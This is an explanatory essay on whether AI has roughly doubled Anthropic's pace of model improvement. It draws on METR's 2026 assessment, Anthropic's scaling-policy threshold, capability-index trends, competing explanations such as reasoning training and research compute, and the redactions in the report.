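The economic models start with how much more researchers get done and calculate the expected effect on the pace of AI progress. Another approach is to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving, compare that with the past, and estimate how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic does this for its own safety policy, and in the fall of 2026 METR did it as an outsider with access to a lot of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, but METR could not publish most of its best evidence.

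### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the dangers of more capable models, contains an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when both of these are true:

- It observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work.
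- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The policy requires a specific speed, but AI only has to be a plausible cause of it. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI by itself would then have made progress 1.8 times as fast. That would not satisfy a rule requiring AI alone to double the pace, but it could meet Anthropic's threshold as Cotra describes it. An expected doubling can also meet the threshold, even if no one has measured it yet.

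### Anthropic's statements from April to November

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered itself "well short of" doubling its overall pace, a phrase METR quoted in July. Staff were reporting a fourfold gain in output at the time, about a tenth of the gain the company thought this would require.

By August Anthropic was much closer to a twofold speedup. The Next Web dates the company's next risk report to August 14 and says it covers the period up to July 15. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk from automated research as low. However, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, found that the company was noticeably less confident in that rating because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

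METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

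This criticism concerns the wording more than the estimate. An error of 2% would have put the indicator above two, and nobody can measure a company's pace that precisely. Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate, but readers could not have known from it that the company considered a doubling plausible.

That fall, Anthropic gave two more estimates of the speed-up in its system cards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites at least 1.5 times from the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model, the smallest Claude size. Anthropic then wrote in its share sale filings that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

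Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The conclusion follows from METR's central estimates, but METR is uncertain enough about them that Anthropic could still be well below the threshold.

### What METR could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as its review. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze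 data.

The team also saw measurements from the main stages of training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR also did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

The data on unreleased models were especially useful. METR could date these models by the day most Anthropic employees got access, and so place them on the same timeline as the released ones. One example is Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August and does not plan to release. A timeline of public launches alone would omit such models, even though they may already be helping to build the next ones.

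### How fast the capability index is rising

METR's main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because a March 2024 model would score near zero on a test hard enough for an October 2026 model.

One simple way to build such a scale is to assume that each model has an ability *C* and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*:

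$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

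The result depends a lot on how one analyzes the data:

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku system card, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| dprkay, allowing for a one-time jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 times |

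The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficult the tasks are. Suppose an older model solves the easiest half of a test and a newer one solves the easiest three quarters. The newer model might be five points better or ten, depending on how much harder the extra tasks are. METR found that most of its alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show which is right. This seems a more serious weakness than the width of the interval. Models are also saturating more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes it harder to tell how good the newest ones are.

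METR offers two explanations for why its estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is an overestimate.

METR's time horizons give some further reason for caution about whether the pace has doubled. In June, Anthropic quoted a recent trend of time horizons doubling every four months, and METR's November update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the pace had doubled, the doubling time should be closer to two months. But time horizons track the best models from any company, so they might not reflect a change at Anthropic, and the two trends may cover some of the same months.

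Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment draws partly on evidence that the public can't see. It applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right, and METR is unsure how far it extends to other work. The figure doesn't mean that Anthropic now finishes a model in half the time. AP (2026) reported more loosely that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

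### Other explanations for the faster rise

A one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models normally improve by 15 points a year, and one year the launch of a larger kind of model adds another seven. Scores rise by 22 points that year, which looks like about one and a half times the old pace, but they rise by only 15 the next year.

Mythos Preview could have been such a jump, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that it was. The newer unreleased models make this less likely because they continue the steeper line. dprkay had Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits the data well, but only if the trend is also steeper afterwards. If the steeper trend begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, it is 1.69 times as steep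 as the earlier one, so a substantial acceleration remains after accounting for the jump.

dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. That is a lot to read into a few points. Model 2 and an early version of another unreleased model also share dates with public models. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models, in which case the graph contains less independent evidence than it seems to.

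In November, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that large-scale reasoning training, rather than coding agents, may explain Anthropic's speed-up, and that OpenAI got the same benefit a year or so earlier. Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. nostalgebraist points out that this change came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since agents were not good enough then.

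This fits the timing well. It could also help explain why the speed-up looks smaller when METR includes other developers, whose models had already begun improving faster. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason its estimate could be too high. The main disagreement is about what has kept the pace high in 2026. If late reasoning training is the whole explanation, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is now doing more of the research, they should rise at an increasing rate as the models improve. dprkay's guess that the pace went from 1.5 to two times would favor the AI explanation, but another year of data would be much better evidence.

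### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025. If it tripled every year both before and after that date, for instance, it would add the same number of points to the index each year. Compute could therefore explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's internal figures to check this, but has not published them.

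METR still had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from hiring or other causes. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% by October 2026. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

The staff interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that coding up a single idea could once take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that people now try far more ideas. Another said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. But two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. A third favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In October polls, they reported an average twelvefold gain, but they voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treats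 the polls as very loose evidence.

For now, the acceleration comes from AI helping people do research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers described "signs of life", early indications that it could soon do so. METR doesn't say how far AI has sped up each stage of training, so outsiders can't tell which parts are closest to automation.

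*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. This finding is very important if correct, because shortages of chips and human reviewers are among the main reasons to expect the gains to level off. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

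If AI has nearly doubled the overall pace, it must have raised the output of researchers by much more. Cotra estimates how much in several steps:

1. Larger training runs provide part of the progress, and their growth has not sped up. Better algorithms must therefore be arriving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers have to be four to nine times as productive.
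3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, keeping up the new pace might take an uplift of about ten times.

The last figure is close to the twelvefold gain staff reported. It refers to serial uplift, the same quantity Kwa estimated from merged code.

Kwa's central estimate for the spring was only 2.5 times. Newer models could explain some of the difference, and Cotra's estimate is very uncertain, but the gap is large enough that something besides faster researchers may also have contributed. Cotra's estimate also surprised people who had followed the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

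### The case for crediting research computing

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) proposes that the missing factor is computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models, but Tadepalli points out that this leaves open faster growth in the computing power researchers use to test ideas.

The argument uses Greenblatt's rule, with its exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research computing. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They now have more ideas ready to test, so each extra chip is worth more to them. With research computing *C* measured relative to its old level, the value of one more unit is proportional to:

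$$\left(\frac{K}{C}\right)^{0.55}$$

If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it should keep adding them until this value falls back to where it started, which happens when *C* = *K*. Research computing then grows by the same factor as researchers' output, and the pace of progress rises by:

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

To double the pace of research, AI would only have to double what researchers get done, provided that the company also doubled their computing. The extra labor would make research 1.46 times as fast and the extra computing 1.37 times, which multiply to 2. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of the speedup and computing for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to computing. The other 20% remains unexplained.

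This could help to reconcile METR's result with the evidence from code. By Greenblatt's figures, doubling the overall pace requires research to go 2.5 times as fast. That takes an uplift of 5.3 times if computing power for experiments stays the same, but only 2.5 times if it grows in step. Kwa's estimate of the uplift is also 2.5 times.

The interviews also give Tadepalli some support. One researcher told METR that they were now limited only by ideas and computing power, and were "no longer bottlenecked on code." METR expects no serious shortage of computing power for experiments over the next 12 months, and Tadepalli suggests this is because Anthropic can keep giving researchers more of it.

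The weakest assumption is that extra computing always costs the same. To give researchers more chips, Anthropic has to buy them or take them away from training and from customers, and each addition is likely to cost more than the last. If costs rise this way, AI deserves a larger share of the credit. In Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, AI gets 80% of the credit only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold each time research computing doubles, which follows from the same equations. That increase would be steep, but perhaps not impossible for a company short of chips.

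Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its computing power. For AI to get 80%, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best possible adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because Anthropic presumably reconsiders every month how to divide its chips.

But the model only calculates what a well-run company would do, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its research computing grew. It was probably growing quickly before October 2025 too, and the old pace already includes the effect of that growth. Growth in computing therefore explains the acceleration only to the extent that it was faster than it otherwise would have been.

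There is also no single correct way to divide credit between two things that depend on each other. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI gave researchers more to test, then without AI neither increase would have happened. Tadepalli thinks METR may have counted the extra computing as an effect of AI for this reason. That is a sensible way to describe what AI caused, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen if chips run short or for judging proposals to limit the computing power that companies use for research. Tadepalli thinks these considerations strengthen the case for such limits.

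The distinction could also affect whether the threshold is met. Anthropic's policy separates acceleration due to AI from acceleration due to computing power, but Cotra's summary of it doesn't cover how to treat computing power that the company added because of AI. If AI gets 80% of the credit for a doubling of the pace, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, compared with 1.44 times if it gets 44%. A clearer rule would specify which figure counts.

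### Redactions and conflicts of interest

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In return, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on it. A table in the report lists what METR could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

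Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a post on X that Brinsa quotes from AP's reporting. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," McCandlish wrote. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details have commercial value and could help rival labs speed up.

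Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for some of the material. Measurements from each stage of training could show competitors where the recent gains came from and where to look for more. It is less clear that competitors would learn much from the factor by which research computing grew, for example, and that figure would help a great deal in answering Tadepalli's question. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers now have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

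Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part before METR had reached any conclusion.

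METR has potential conflicts of interest. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could reduce its future access. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models. None of this suggests a bias toward a high estimate in particular. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

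Critics have been suspicious of Anthropic's incentives since the June essay, which appeared a week after the company first filed for a stock market listing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic wanted the slowdown it discussed. On this view, a warning that Claude may soon build its own successor also advertises Claude. By November the share sale was much closer, and investors could read in the filing that AI might soon dramatically accelerate the company's progress.

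Marketing explains the August risk report poorly, though. Anthropic told the public that it had not reached a factor of two, while privately considering it plausible that it had. A company that wanted to look as fast as possible probably wouldn't do that. Anthropic also had a reason to understate its speed, since a higher figure would have meant crossing its own warning threshold. Because the company had reasons both to overstate and to understate its speed, one can't correct its figures by simply lowering them.

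The remaining solution is for someone else to see the data. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if the alternative were no investigation, but also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. This could give lawmakers the full report without revealing it to the company's competitors.
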